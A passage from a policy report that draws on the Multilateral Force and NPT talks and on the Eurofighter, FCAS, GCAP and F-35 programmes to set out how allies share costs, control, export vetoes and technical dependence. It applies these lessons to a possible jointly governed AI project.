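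After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, his successors took a harder line. Gromyko said that his government would regard an MLF in any form as a hostile act, and in January 1966 Kosygin threatened "all measures" necessary for security if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons, even through some "atomic committee". American officials could not tell how much of this was real alarm and how much was an attempt to split NATO. The American draft non-proliferation treaty of 1965 banned transfers of nuclear weapons into the *national* control of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a joint fleet with an American veto. The Soviet draft of the same year denied non-nuclear states any right to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this could have outlawed NATO's existing nuclear arrangements.

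The fleet was never built, so it never became clear what "all measures" meant. The recorded Soviet response was diplomatic: formal notes, verbal attacks at the disarmament talks in Geneva and demands for treaty language. This is good evidence that nuclear sharing inside an alliance can alarm a rival, but weak evidence about whether the fleet would have led to more Soviet missiles.

### Articles I and II

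The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) settled the dispute. Article I bars nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and Article II bars the other parties from receiving them. A jointly owned fleet would have broken Article I even with an American veto on firing, because an international body would have owned the warheads. The British had already suggested a similar ban for the ANF, whose charter would have prohibited the transfer of weapons to non-nuclear countries, individually or as a group.

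American and Soviet negotiators drafted most of this in New York in the last week of September 1966. That week Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer, so long as the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. The Soviets dropped their wording against "participation" and "access", and passages that would have prohibited training allied forces or stationing American weapons on allied soil. In return they got a ban on transfers through a group of states. Gromyko was not yet satisfied. According to a Soviet record of 22 November in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1966), he complained that the American draft did not rule out joint control by an alliance. The two governments agreed on a text in December.

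Both sides accepted that the treaty would not apply in a general war, when "all bets are off" (American notes, National Security Archive, 1966). They left much else unwritten. West Germany sent twelve detailed questions about what the treaty allowed. The Americans reduced them to four and answered in writing. They said the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them. It did not deal with allied planning, or with American weapons on allied territory as long as the Americans kept control. A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain. In April 1967 the Americans gave these answers to the Soviet delegation, which took them without comment. Washington wanted only this silence, because a public contradiction would have given Germans and Italians who disliked the treaty a reason to reject it.

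### A seat in the planning room

NATO gave the West Germans a part in consultation and planning, which officials called "software". McNamara had proposed a committee of defence ministers for this in mid-1965, and in early 1966 its working group began to discuss the Soviet threat, the forces available and how a nuclear war might go. In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in April 1967. The United States, Britain and West Germany had permanent seats.

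The older arrangements also stayed in place. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, the United States now keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, where allied forces train to use them but may use them only if authorised in a conflict. Every NATO member except France belongs to the planning group.

West Germany eventually joined the NPT and never built a bomb. This is weak evidence that information and a voice can satisfy a military motive without joint ownership, because Bonn had few alternatives. When Erhard suggested that West Germany and the United States might share weapons bilaterally, Johnson warned him off, and Moscow had made clear that it opposed any German access. The Germans also kept asking for firmer rights, and in March 1968 Johnson approved special arrangements for consulting them, according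 to the U.S. State Department's *Introduction* to its documents on Western Europe. The Multilateral Force plan did not remove the national forces that already existed. Johnson had hoped that an agreement would lead Britain to give up strategic deterrence, but both Britain and France kept their weapons.

### An obstacle or a bargaining chip?

On one reading, nuclear sharing inside the Western bloc blocked agreement between the blocs until Washington gave it up. The timing is consistent with this. Gromyko offered to sign a treaty without the MLF in 1963, and the dispute over transfer and control then held up the talks for almost three years, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study. The US arms control agency's own history, now at the LBJ Library (2025), places the "breakthrough" between September 1966 and August 1967, and the drafting took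 days once Erhard and Johnson had given up the fleet. This reading also fits the long delay after December 1964. Johnson had stopped pushing for the fleet but had not renounced it, and the possibility that it might still be built kept Moscow suspicious for 21 months. Nuclear sharing was not the only obstacle, because the allies went on arguing about inspections long after the fleet was abandoned.

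The other reading is that the plan served as a bargaining chip. In October 1965 Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House staff, suggested that the Soviet Union might drop its language against NATO's existing arrangements if the United States gave up the MLF. The final bargain was very close to that. Moscow had also protested in 1965 that McNamara's committee would give the Germans a role in nuclear strategy, but it came to tolerate the planning group, perhaps because a committee seemed harmless compared with a fleet that Germans would have co-owned.

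There is little sign that Washington created the MLF to trade it away. When Senator Kennedy, a brother of the late president, suggested changing the plan to meet Soviet objections, a White House memo in the LBJ Library (2025) noted that none of the government's main papers on the MLF had proposed this. The United States may also have gained less from the trade than it seems, since Dobrynin and Khrushchev had both been willing to accept NATO's existing arrangements in 1963. The first reading therefore explains the three lost years better, while the second describes how they ended. By 1966 the allies had already failed to agree on the fleet, so the United States lost almost nothing by giving it up. An alliance that had built a joint AI project and come to depend on it would lose much more by making the same concession.

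## Eurofighter and its successors: consortia of equals

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain develop the Eurofighter together, but each owns the aircraft it buys and can send them into combat without the others' consent. This avoids the problem with the Multilateral Force, in which any member could have stopped the fleet from firing. The four decide together how to build and improve the plane and, to a large extent, who else may buy it. No country has the final say in these decisions, so the programme shows what happens when allies try to develop an advanced weapon as equals.

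### How four countries divided one aircraft

Each country's share of the work followed its planned orders. In the 1980s Britain and West Germany each meant to buy 250 aircraft, Italy 165 and Spain 100. British factories make the front fuselage and the tail fin, German ones the centre fuselage, Italian ones the left wing and Spanish ones the right. Each country also has its own final assembly line, although a single line would almost certainly have been cheaper.

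This gave governments a reason to overstate their needs, because a large planned order brought a large share of the development work years before they had to pay for the aircraft. After the Cold War all four cut their orders, Germany by far the most. Based on the new figures, Germany's share of the work should have fallen to about a quarter, but it did not want to lose that work. In January 1996 it settled the dispute by agreeing to buy another 40 aircraft.

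| | Planned in the 1980s | After the cuts | After the 1996 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 (33%) | 232 (40%) | 232 (37%) |
| Germany | 250 (33%) | 140 (24%) | 180 (29%) |
| Italy | 165 (22%) | 121 (21%) | 121 (20%) |
| Spain | 100 (13%) | 87 (15%) | 87 (14%) |

The governments act through NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency, near Munich. (The Tornado is an older aircraft that Britain, Germany and Italy built together.) NETMA is legally a NATO body, but it signs contracts on behalf of the governments in the programme. Its contracts are with two companies that the manufacturers own jointly, Eurofighter GmbH for the aircraft and Eurojet for the engines. Eurofighter GmbH passes most of the work back to its owners: BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy, and Airbus, which represents both Germany and Spain.

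All four governments must agree on major decisions. If one wants a new radar or missile before the others do, it has to either persuade them to share the cost or pay for the work alone. Leaving is also difficult. In 1992 the German defence minister, Volker Rühe, tried to drop the aircraft because he considered it too expensive for a newly reunified country. But Germany had already spent heavily and would have owed its partners more money if it withdrew. It stayed in return for a cheaper specification.

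### Why France left in 1985

Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began the project together, and in 1983 their air forces agreed on an outline of the fighter they wanted. France needed a lighter aircraft than the others did because its navy would fly it from carriers. It also wanted the French manufacturer Dassault to lead the design. At a meeting in Turin in August 1985, Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France. Spain hesitated but joined them the following month.

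France built the Rafale alone. It had to pay for all of the development, but it got a fighter that can land on a carrier and deliver French nuclear weapons, and no partner can stop it from selling the aircraft abroad. France was able to leave the joint programme because Dassault had designed the Mirage fighters and another French company, Snecma, had built their engines. Italy and Spain had no comparable alternative.

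### What the auditors found

Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reviewed the Eurofighter, known in Britain as the Typhoon, in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011). It found that the cost of each plane had risen by 75 per cent and that the aircraft would not be able to perform all its roles until 2018. *Typhoon aircraft overspend slammed* (Smulian, 2011) gives the figures behind the increase: Britain expected to spend £20.2 billion on development and production, 20 per cent more than planned, for 72 fewer aircraft. The cost of development alone had more than doubled since 1987, to £6.7 billion.

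Most of the 75 per cent rise in unit cost comes from the smaller order. Britain had committed to 232 aircraft but now planned to take 160, FlightGlobal reported. The total cost rose by 20 per cent, and dividing it among 160 aircraft instead of 232 makes each one about 74 per cent more expensive. A cut of that size would also have raised the unit cost of a purely British fighter.

The Royal Air Force planned to have the Eurofighter in service by the end of 1998 but did not receive it until 2003. An earlier audit, reported by The Independent, found that work-sharing had led to overruns of £662 million and a three-year delay in development. There were also management failures in the flight-control computer system. The designers made the aircraft unstable to improve its agility, so it cannot fly without this system. The system is the part of the plane that most resembles an AI model, since it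 is a single piece of software on which everything else depends.

According to DefenceTalk's account of the audit, the partners' aims had diverged by 2011 and decisions were slow. The Royal Air Force also flew the Typhoon less than it had planned because of problems with spare parts and other support. A member may depend on its partners to keep its aircraft flying even if it is free to use them as it likes.

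The auditors blamed both collaboration and the British defence ministry, which had based its main investment decisions on over-optimistic assumptions. Governments do this in national projects as well. Britain ran the Nimrod MRA4 patrol aircraft programme on its own, and the government cancelled it in 2010 because it was so far over budget and behind schedule.

### The square-root rule

Defence economists, notably Keith Hartley of the University of York, use the rule of thumb that the total development cost of a joint programme rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft alone for a cost *C*, *n* countries together will spend *C* × √*n*, or *C* ÷ √*n* each if they split the bill equally.

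With two partners, the total cost rises by 41 per cent and each pays 71 per cent of the cost of going alone. With four, the total doubles and each pays half. Each new member brings a smaller saving, so a fifth would cut each partner's bill only from 50 to 45 per cent of the national cost, while adding another government to satisfy.

The Eurofighter partners split the cost unequally. If a country's share of the cost matches its share of the orders, Spain, with 14 per cent, pays 28 per cent of what its own fighter would have cost, and Britain, with 37 per cent, pays about 75 per cent. A country that wanted half of the work in a four-nation project, and paid for half, would save nothing. Collaboration on these terms saves less for a country that wants to lead than for one that wants a small share, which may help to explain why France left.

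The evidence that joint projects cost more in total is fairly good, but the evidence for the square-root rule in particular is weak. Nobody can observe what a joint project would have cost one country, so economists rely on officials' estimates or on comparisons with a different aircraft. Most joint projects have between two and four partners, and over that range a square root looks much like a straight line. The doubling of Britain's development costs does not confirm the rule, because the 1987 forecast was already for a four-nation aircraft.

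Under a companion rule, development time rises with the cube root of the number of partners, so four partners should take about 59 per cent longer than one. The Rafale, France's national fighter, hardly supports this. The French navy formed its first Rafale squadron in 2001 and the air force its first operational one in 2006, so the Rafale arrived at about the same time as the Eurofighter. Both programmes suffered from budget cuts after the Cold War, and these may have mattered more than the number of partners.

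Neither rule covers production, where a long run can save partners money by lowering the cost of each aircraft. Four assembly lines reduce that saving.

### The consent of partners to exports

Each government licenses exports from its own factories. Since no one can finish a Eurofighter without the German centre fuselage, Germany can block a sale that Britain has negotiated. Italy or Spain could in principle do the same.

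Germany used this power against Saudi Arabia, which had already bought 72 of the aircraft and in March 2018 signed a memorandum of intent with Britain for another 48. That month Germany's new coalition agreed to stop approving arms for countries directly involved in the war in Yemen. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October, Germany halted arms exports to the kingdom. Britain protested that this also held up parts for joint programmes. Germany later let some parts through but kept blocking new Eurofighters until January 2024. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, then withdrew the objection, pointing out that Saudi Arabia was shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. By that time Saudi Arabia had asked Dassault about the Rafale.

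Turkey had a shorter wait. Germany resisted a sale at first but approved it in July 2025, and that October Britain and Turkey signed a contract worth about £8 billion for 20 aircraft. In both cases Germany dropped its objections as its view of the buyer's strategic importance changed, and the original agreement among the partners played little part.

British officials and manufacturers tend to regard the German veto as a defect, while opponents of the war in Yemen saw it as one of the few limits on arming Saudi Arabia. An alliance worried about powerful AI spreading to unreliable governments might want a similar veto, though it would have to accept that any member could use it for domestic political reasons.

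In 2019, France and Germany tried to settle export disputes over their next aircraft in advance. They agreed not to oppose each other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless their direct interests or national security were at stake. They never produced the fighter, so the agreement was never tested on it.

### FCAS: a leader without the power to lead

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. It was to include a fighter, drones that would fly with it, and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them. To avoid design by committee, the governments named a lead company for each part, with Dassault leading on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud.

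The governments also wanted each country to have about a third of the work, and the two principles clashed. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it had twice Dassault's share of the work on the fighter, even though Dassault was supposed to be in charge. Dassault wanted the authority to choose suppliers and settle technical disputes, but Airbus insisted on the balance the governments had agreed. In 2025 German reports put the French demand at about 80 per cent of the work on the fighter, although Dassault maintained that the issue was leadership, not percentages.

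The two air forces also wanted different aircraft. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, said Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier, and he doubted whether it needed a new manned fighter at all (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The partners had also disagreed about carrier capability in 1985.

In June 2026 Merz and Macron gave up on the fighter. A German official told AFP the leaders had concluded that the companies would not reach an agreement (Space War, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) reports that the programme had taken nine years and €4 billion without producing a prototype. The governments plan to continue with the network that was to connect aircraft and drones. Rinke's sources described keeping the FCAS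 name for it as a way to save face, but allies may also find it easier to share the links between their weapons than to share the most prestigious weapon.

France is going ahead alone for the second time. The defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all the money invested so far would still be useful for a French fighter (Space War, *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*). The defence ministry intends to start work towards a flying prototype in 2027 and full development in 2029, according to Lausson (2026, *Successeur du Rafale*), who adds that France might still take on Sweden or India as a partner. The aircraft is now called ACF (Business AM, *La France souhaite développer elle-même un nouvel avion de combat d'ici 2029*, 2026).

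### GCAP: a treaty, an agency and one company

Britain, Italy and Japan are building a rival aircraft in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). In December 2023 they signed a treaty that set up an international organisation, based in Britain, to manage the programme for all three governments. BAE Systems, Leonardo and the Japanese company JAIEC each own a third of Edgewing, the programme's single main contractor. The first head of the government organisation was Japanese, and the first chief executive of Edgewing was Italian.

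The main difference from FCAS is that Edgewing has authority over the design of the whole aircraft. Engineers from different countries who disagree can, at least in principle, take the matter to a common boss. GCAP still has national shares, however. Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin in October 2026, with one in Britain and one in Japan to follow, according to *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* (West, 2026). The treaty did not end suspicion among the partners either. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not sharing enough of its technology.

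Money has caused the worst delay so far. Britain postponed its defence investment plan, due in 2025, while ministers and generals fought over the budget. In April 2026 the partners signed a £686 million contract to keep the engineers at work for three months. The British plan appeared on 30 June, the day the contract ran out, with £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years. According to an analyst quoted in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026), Japan's prime minister had reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and see the French instead.

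Three days later the partners gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*). The aircraft is still due in 2035. As of December 2026, GCAP is therefore in better shape than the other programme, but it has not yet reached the stage at which the Eurofighter's largest overruns appeared.

### Germany looks for partners

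Germany has no joint fighter programme, and its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, says that German industry cannot manage a fighter project alone. dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026) describes his two options. Germany could join GCAP, an option the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered in October, or Airbus could develop an aircraft for the early 2040s with other European partners. Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027.

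Pistorius wants to know whether German entry would delay GCAP, and he thinks the members would hardly accept a delay. Airbus does not want to be a junior partner, according to aero.de's *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026). Its German workers have "firmly rejected" joining, according to Aviation Week's *German Airbus Workers Reject GCAP Membership*. In June, Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, had announced their own alliance, "Team Gen 6", which Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* describes.

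A defence ministry paper reportedly recommends Sweden and Spain as partners instead of Britain (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026). hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reports that in late November the government was still exploring both options, and that a member of parliament from Merz's party was arguing for Sweden and Spain, possibly with Canada. Germany's search shows how much bargaining power a state loses if it joins a programme late, because the founders have already divided the work and settled on a design.

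The record partly supports the idea that a shared project can replace national ones. Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain did not develop their own fighters alongside the Eurofighter, though Britain could perhaps have done so at great expense. France, which had the means to build alone, left the Eurofighter project and chose a national fighter again when FCAS collapsed. An alliance of equals therefore seems less likely to replace the national programme of a member that can build alone. Britain's atomic project similarly suggests that a national programme depends on a member having both the motive and the means. But needing partners does not guarantee that a member will stay. Germany agreed to drop the FCAS fighter without having another to turn to.

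The Eurofighter provides very little evidence of how rivals react to joint development. Its designers were responding to new Soviet fighters, the MiG-29 and Su-27, but the Soviet Union had dissolved before the plane first flew in 1994. Moscow would have had little reason to care whether four countries shared the work or each built a fighter alone.

### Several governments, one model

The countries in a fighter programme can agree by treaty who builds the wings, the engines and each section of the fuselage. They cannot divide a large AI model this way, because thousands of chips adjust the same set of numbers during training and constantly exchange results, and no part of the finished model is useful by itself. Engineers can spread training over several sites if the connections are fast enough, but this adds complications, and no site ends up with its own separate part of the model.

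Governments could still divide the work around the training run. One member could host the main data centre and another could supply electricity, while others tested the model, guarded it against theft or adapted it for their armed forces. Allocating these jobs according to how much each member planned to use the model would repeat the Eurofighter programme's mistake of rewarding inflated orders. An AI project could instead award work by competition, as the F-35 programme does, though members that won little might become less willing to fund it.

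The square-root rule may overestimate the cost of sharing an AI project. Chips and electricity account for much of the cost of training, and a cluster of a given size costs the same whether one government owns it or four do. The overhead would grow if every member insisted on its own data centre, as the Eurofighter partners insisted on their own assembly lines, or if engineers had to wait for four governments to agree on each technical choice. A single company with authority over the whole design, like Edgewing, would reduce the delays. Avoiding duplicate data centres would depend on the members' political restraint, which the Turin site suggests is limited even in GCAP.

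Differences over requirements should also be less serious in an AI project. No aircraft can be both light enough for a French carrier and ideal for a German airfield, but members can adapt one general model to many purposes after training. They would be more likely to quarrel over who leads, because a model has no separate part, like an aircraft's wing, that could be given to a country that did not lead.

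Delay would do far more damage to a shared AI project than to a fighter programme. The Eurofighter arrived more than four years late and still has decades of service ahead of it, whereas a competitor can overtake a frontier model within months. If one member's budget dispute held up an AI project as Britain's held up GCAP, the project could lose its lead before the money arrived. Members could guard against this by paying several years' contributions in advance. GCAP's treaty did not provide that protection, because the work still depended on each government finding its share on time.

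The Eurofighter's division of rights might suit a shared AI project better than its division of work. Every member could receive its own copy of the model weights and use it without asking the others, but would need their consent before passing it to anyone else. This consent rule would be weaker than it is for aircraft. Germany can stop a British sale because it makes a part the buyer needs, but a member with a complete copy of the weights could pass it on without its partners' help. Only law and the threat of losing future versions would deter it from doing so. Each copy would also give foreign spies another place to steal the model.

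## The F-35: a partnership around one lead nation

The United States is the undisputed leader of the F-35 programme. It wanted a stealth fighter (hard to detect on radar) for its air force, navy and marines, and in October 2001 it chose the American company Lockheed Martin to build one. Eight allies helped pay for development, but the Pentagon runs the office that manages the programme, and American forces own most of the aircraft. Having a clear leader spared the programme the fight over leadership that broke up FCAS. Members worry instead about what would happen to their aircraft if the United States stopped helping them.

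### What the partners paid and what they received

The Pentagon placed the eight allies in three levels according to their payments.

| Level | Countries | Payment towards development | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion | Senior staff in the programme office and a voice in the requirements |
| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million | A few staff and a smaller voice |
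| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $100–200 million each | Mainly information |

The allies' payments came to about $4.5 billion, roughly 13 per cent of the expected cost of development. In 2001 the Pentagon put that cost at $34.4 billion, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Britain had helped to write the requirements since the 1990s. It needed a jet to replace its Harriers that could take off from a short deck and land vertically, and one of the three versions of the F-35 does this. The US Marines wanted the same thing, so it is hard to say how much difference British money made. Partners at every level can buy the aircraft without the surcharge for development costs that other foreign customers normally owe.

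A later agreement, which the partners began signing in late 2006, covers production, support and upgrades. It gives them real power over how they share costs. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports nearly 100 rules for dividing them, and the programme office needs the consent of every affected member to depart from one. Officials told GAO that these arrangements limit their flexibility to change how they maintain the fleet.

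Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, award work by competition, and members may not demand a fixed share of it. British firms make about 15 per cent of each aircraft by value, including the rear fuselage and the ejection seat, although Britain plans to buy only about 4 per cent of all F-35s. Under the Eurofighter's rule, which matches work to orders, British factories would have received about a quarter as much. Competition removes the incentive to inflate orders, but it favours countries that already have strong aerospace firms. When some partners complained that they were winning too little work, Lockheed Martin set aside a limited number of contracts for them. Italy paid for its own assembly line. Canada, which usually makes foreign arms suppliers guarantee work for Canadian firms, had to loosen that requirement before the F-35 could enter its most recent fighter competition.

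### Cost, delay and readiness

Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 1,355 F-35s by 27 August 2026, according to its *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026). US forces operate over 800 of them. Sandboxx's *Lockheed Martin delivered record number of F-35s in 2025* lists 20 countries in the programme: the United States, its seven remaining partners, and 12 states that joined as customers. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 191 jets in 2025 and says it is building them five times faster than any other allied fighter in production (Lockheed Martin, *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025*, 2026).

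A single leader did not keep costs down. The Pentagon's estimate for developing and buying its aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023, partly because it added upgrades. The original development phase ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. Operating the American fleet over its 77-year life brings the total to over $2 trillion. In 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days. GAO found that the current set of upgrades, Block 4, will cost over $6 billion more than planned and finish at least five years late, with fewer new capabilities than the Pentagon first promised. Since one government and one main contractor made most of the decisions, these overruns suggest that bargaining among partners explains only part of the Eurofighter's troubles.

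In fiscal year 2025, American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 per cent of the time and all of them 25 per cent of the time, down from 67 and 38 per cent in 2021. GAO attributes this mainly to a shortage of spare parts and too little repair capacity. The programme office had spent its money on new aircraft and neglected what was needed to maintain them. It now aims to raise the two rates to 80 and 65 per cent by 2030, which would cost an extra $13.7 billion.

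Unfinished software made matters worse. Lockheed Martin announced in January 2026 that it had completed the software for TR-3, the computer upgrade that Block 4 needs. Yet *GAO Report*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the June audit, still described an influx of delivered jets that were not ready for their missions. Partners have the same problems. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2025 that British F-35s could perform at least one mission about half as often as the defence ministry wanted.

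Members cannot count on seeing audits of the programme. In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of the GAO's annual review of F-35 production and upgrades for the first time in over 20 years (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*). A minister told Parliament in September that Britain, the largest foreign contributor, had still not seen the review (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Canada's defence department refuses to say whether it has a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). The members of an AI project would need a firm right to see test results, because a model's faults are harder for outsiders to notice than a grounded aircraft.

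### Source code and Britain's threat to leave

Source code is the text of a program as engineers write it. An air force without the source code can run the F-35's software but cannot properly inspect or change it, for example to add its own missile.

In March 2006 the British minister for defence procurement, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon wanted to cancel an alternative engine that Rolls-Royce was developing with General Electric. In May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 while keeping its operational sovereignty. Drayson signed the production agreement in December.

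Despite the promise, the United States did not release the code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who handled the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive it. Instead, the United States would set up a facility to reprogram the software for them. It had reason to be careful, since hackers whom American officials linked to China had been stealing data on the aircraft. Britain had made its threat when it had most leverage, before committing to production, and had received only a political assurance. The threat was not very convincing, because Britain was planning two aircraft carriers for the F-35 and had no other jet that could fly from them without major changes to the ships.

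### Mission data, logistics and spare parts

Before each flight, ground staff load mission data files onto the F-35. These contain threat libraries, which the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars and missiles, and the information it uses to plot a safe route. An F-35 with old files can still fly, but enemy air defences are more likely to detect it and shoot it down.

Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) explain in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that the work on these files takes place in the United States under American rules. A US Air Force unit programs and tests the files for 11 foreign operators, which pay the whole cost. American policy forbids these operators to run independent tests outside the continental United States. A member can therefore request and pay for changes, but it cannot check the results independently at home.

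The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which the programme is replacing with ODIN. The network also orders spare parts, keeps maintenance records and collects the data that the jet's sensors recorded in flight. Foreign users worried about how much of this information went to the United States, and several paid for filters to withhold some of it. A member that lost its connection would stop receiving both parts and fresh mission data.

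Members share a pool of spare parts, and the US government owns each part until someone installs it in an aircraft. The pool holds about 26 million parts worth $31 billion at over 700 sites worldwide, according to GAO's *F-35 Program*, but the Pentagon's records of them are unreliable. *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026) reports that about 17,000 parts worth $1.3 billion are missing from the Pentagon's property system. Manufacturers also seal many electronic units to comply with export controls, so a member has to send them to approved sites for repair.

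The pool also makes it hard for a junior member to use its own parts as leverage. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel because of the war in Gaza. It exempted parts that went into the F-35 pool, saying it could not stop them from reaching Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet. Germany found it much easier to block Eurofighter sales.

Upgrades create another dependence, because members have to wait their turn to add national weapons. The National Audit Office expected British F-35s to lack a long-range missile for attacking ground targets until the early 2030s. Britain is developing one, but needs Lockheed Martin and the Block 4 upgrade to make it work on the aircraft.

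The American government itself depends on the manufacturers, which hold much of the technical data for repairs. GAO has warned about this since 2014. Military mechanics still cannot fix some serious corrosion without a contractor's help. A government that led an AI project through a private developer could become similarly dependent if its contract did not give it the model weights and the means to retrain the model.

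### Israel's exception

Israel obtained much more freedom than the partners that had paid for development. It can operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install Israeli software and carry out major overhauls at home. Trevithick and Rogoway describe it as the only country with such a deal. It also has its own test aircraft. Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, though it seems to have some extra sources.

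Israel contributed far less to development than Britain did and bought its jets largely with American military aid, so its payments cannot explain the difference. It had an unusually close relationship with Washington, strong support in Congress, and an electronics industry able to make its own systems. It also fights often and insisted on being able to adapt the aircraft quickly. Influence over the lead nation seems to have mattered more than official tier.

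Israel adds its own systems to the F-35 without having all of the source code, which also shows that the aircraft's technology does not require every user to depend on the United States as heavily as most do. An ally in an AI project might similarly use secret data to adapt its own copy of the model. Once one ally had obtained this right, others would probably ask for it too. The United States might find it easier to make an exception for one trusted state than to write such rights into a treaty for all of them.

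### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined as a Level 3 partner in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 F-35s. Its firms made more than 900 components and did 6 to 7 per cent of the programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). Turkey formally received its first jet at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft never left the United States.

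Turkey had also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that its radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35, and they warned for months that Turkey could not have both. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within days the United States removed Turkey from the programme, with the support of other partners. Turkey lost aircraft it had already paid for and billions of dollars in expected work.

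Turkey's share of F-35 production made its removal from the programme slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on finding new suppliers, and it kept buying some Turkish parts until about 2022 because it could not replace them immediately.

Congress then passed a law barring the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the system and would get the jets. The State Department, when asked, said that its position had not changed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants to verify that the S-400s have gone before any sale, and nobody has announced which country will take the S-400s. Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, wants to settle the matter before 2027 and return on the original terms, with 100 aircraft, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump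 says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. As with Britain's access to atomic research after the war, a president's assurance gives an ally little security if Congress has legislated otherwise.

In the meantime, Turkey has ordered Eurofighters and is developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. Turkey began planning a national fighter around 2010, when it was still an F-35 partner in good standing, and losing the F-35 made the project more urgent. The prototype uses American engines, so the United States has some control over it too.

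### The "kill switch" debate

After the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers began to ask whether the United States could switch off allied F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that it could. The Swiss defence department said Switzerland could use its aircraft for its own defence without anyone's consent. The Pentagon's programme office said there was "no kill switch" and promised full support to all users.

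Analysts mostly accepted the denial but thought it didn't address the real problem. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* that ending maintenance, parts shipments and access to American networks would soon hobble a foreign fleet. Nobody knows exactly how long a fleet would last, since that depends on local stocks and how many jets mechanics could strip for parts. The American fleet has low readiness even with full support, which suggests that an isolated one would not last long.

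Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, agrees about the dependence but thinks Europeans worry about it too much. His RUSI paper *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* argues that if the United States cut off an ally's F-35s in wartime, it would be actively preventing that ally from defending itself. Most European NATO members would then have bigger problems than their F-35s, because they also rely on the United States to suppress enemy air defences, command large operations and resupply them with munitions. He advises them to keep buying the F-35, since Europe makes no substitute.

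This argument is persuasive for a Russian attack on NATO, but less so for a dispute with the United States. Bronk notes that Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark and repeatedly said that Canada should become part of the United States. An ally might also want to fight a war that Washington disapproved of. In those cases, dependence on American support could be the main problem.

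Governments reached different decisions:

- Canada began a review in March 2025 of its plan to buy 88 jets. It has committed to only 16 and set no deadline for a decision, according to Buckby (2026), in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*. The review was still open on 29 October 2026, after the first two aircraft had arrived (paNOW's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, 2026). Industry sources told Charron (2026), in *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*, that the government was considering a mixed fleet with the Swedish Gripen.
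- Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. The FCAS fighter collapsed ten months later, and no European jet can replace the Harriers on Spain's carrier.
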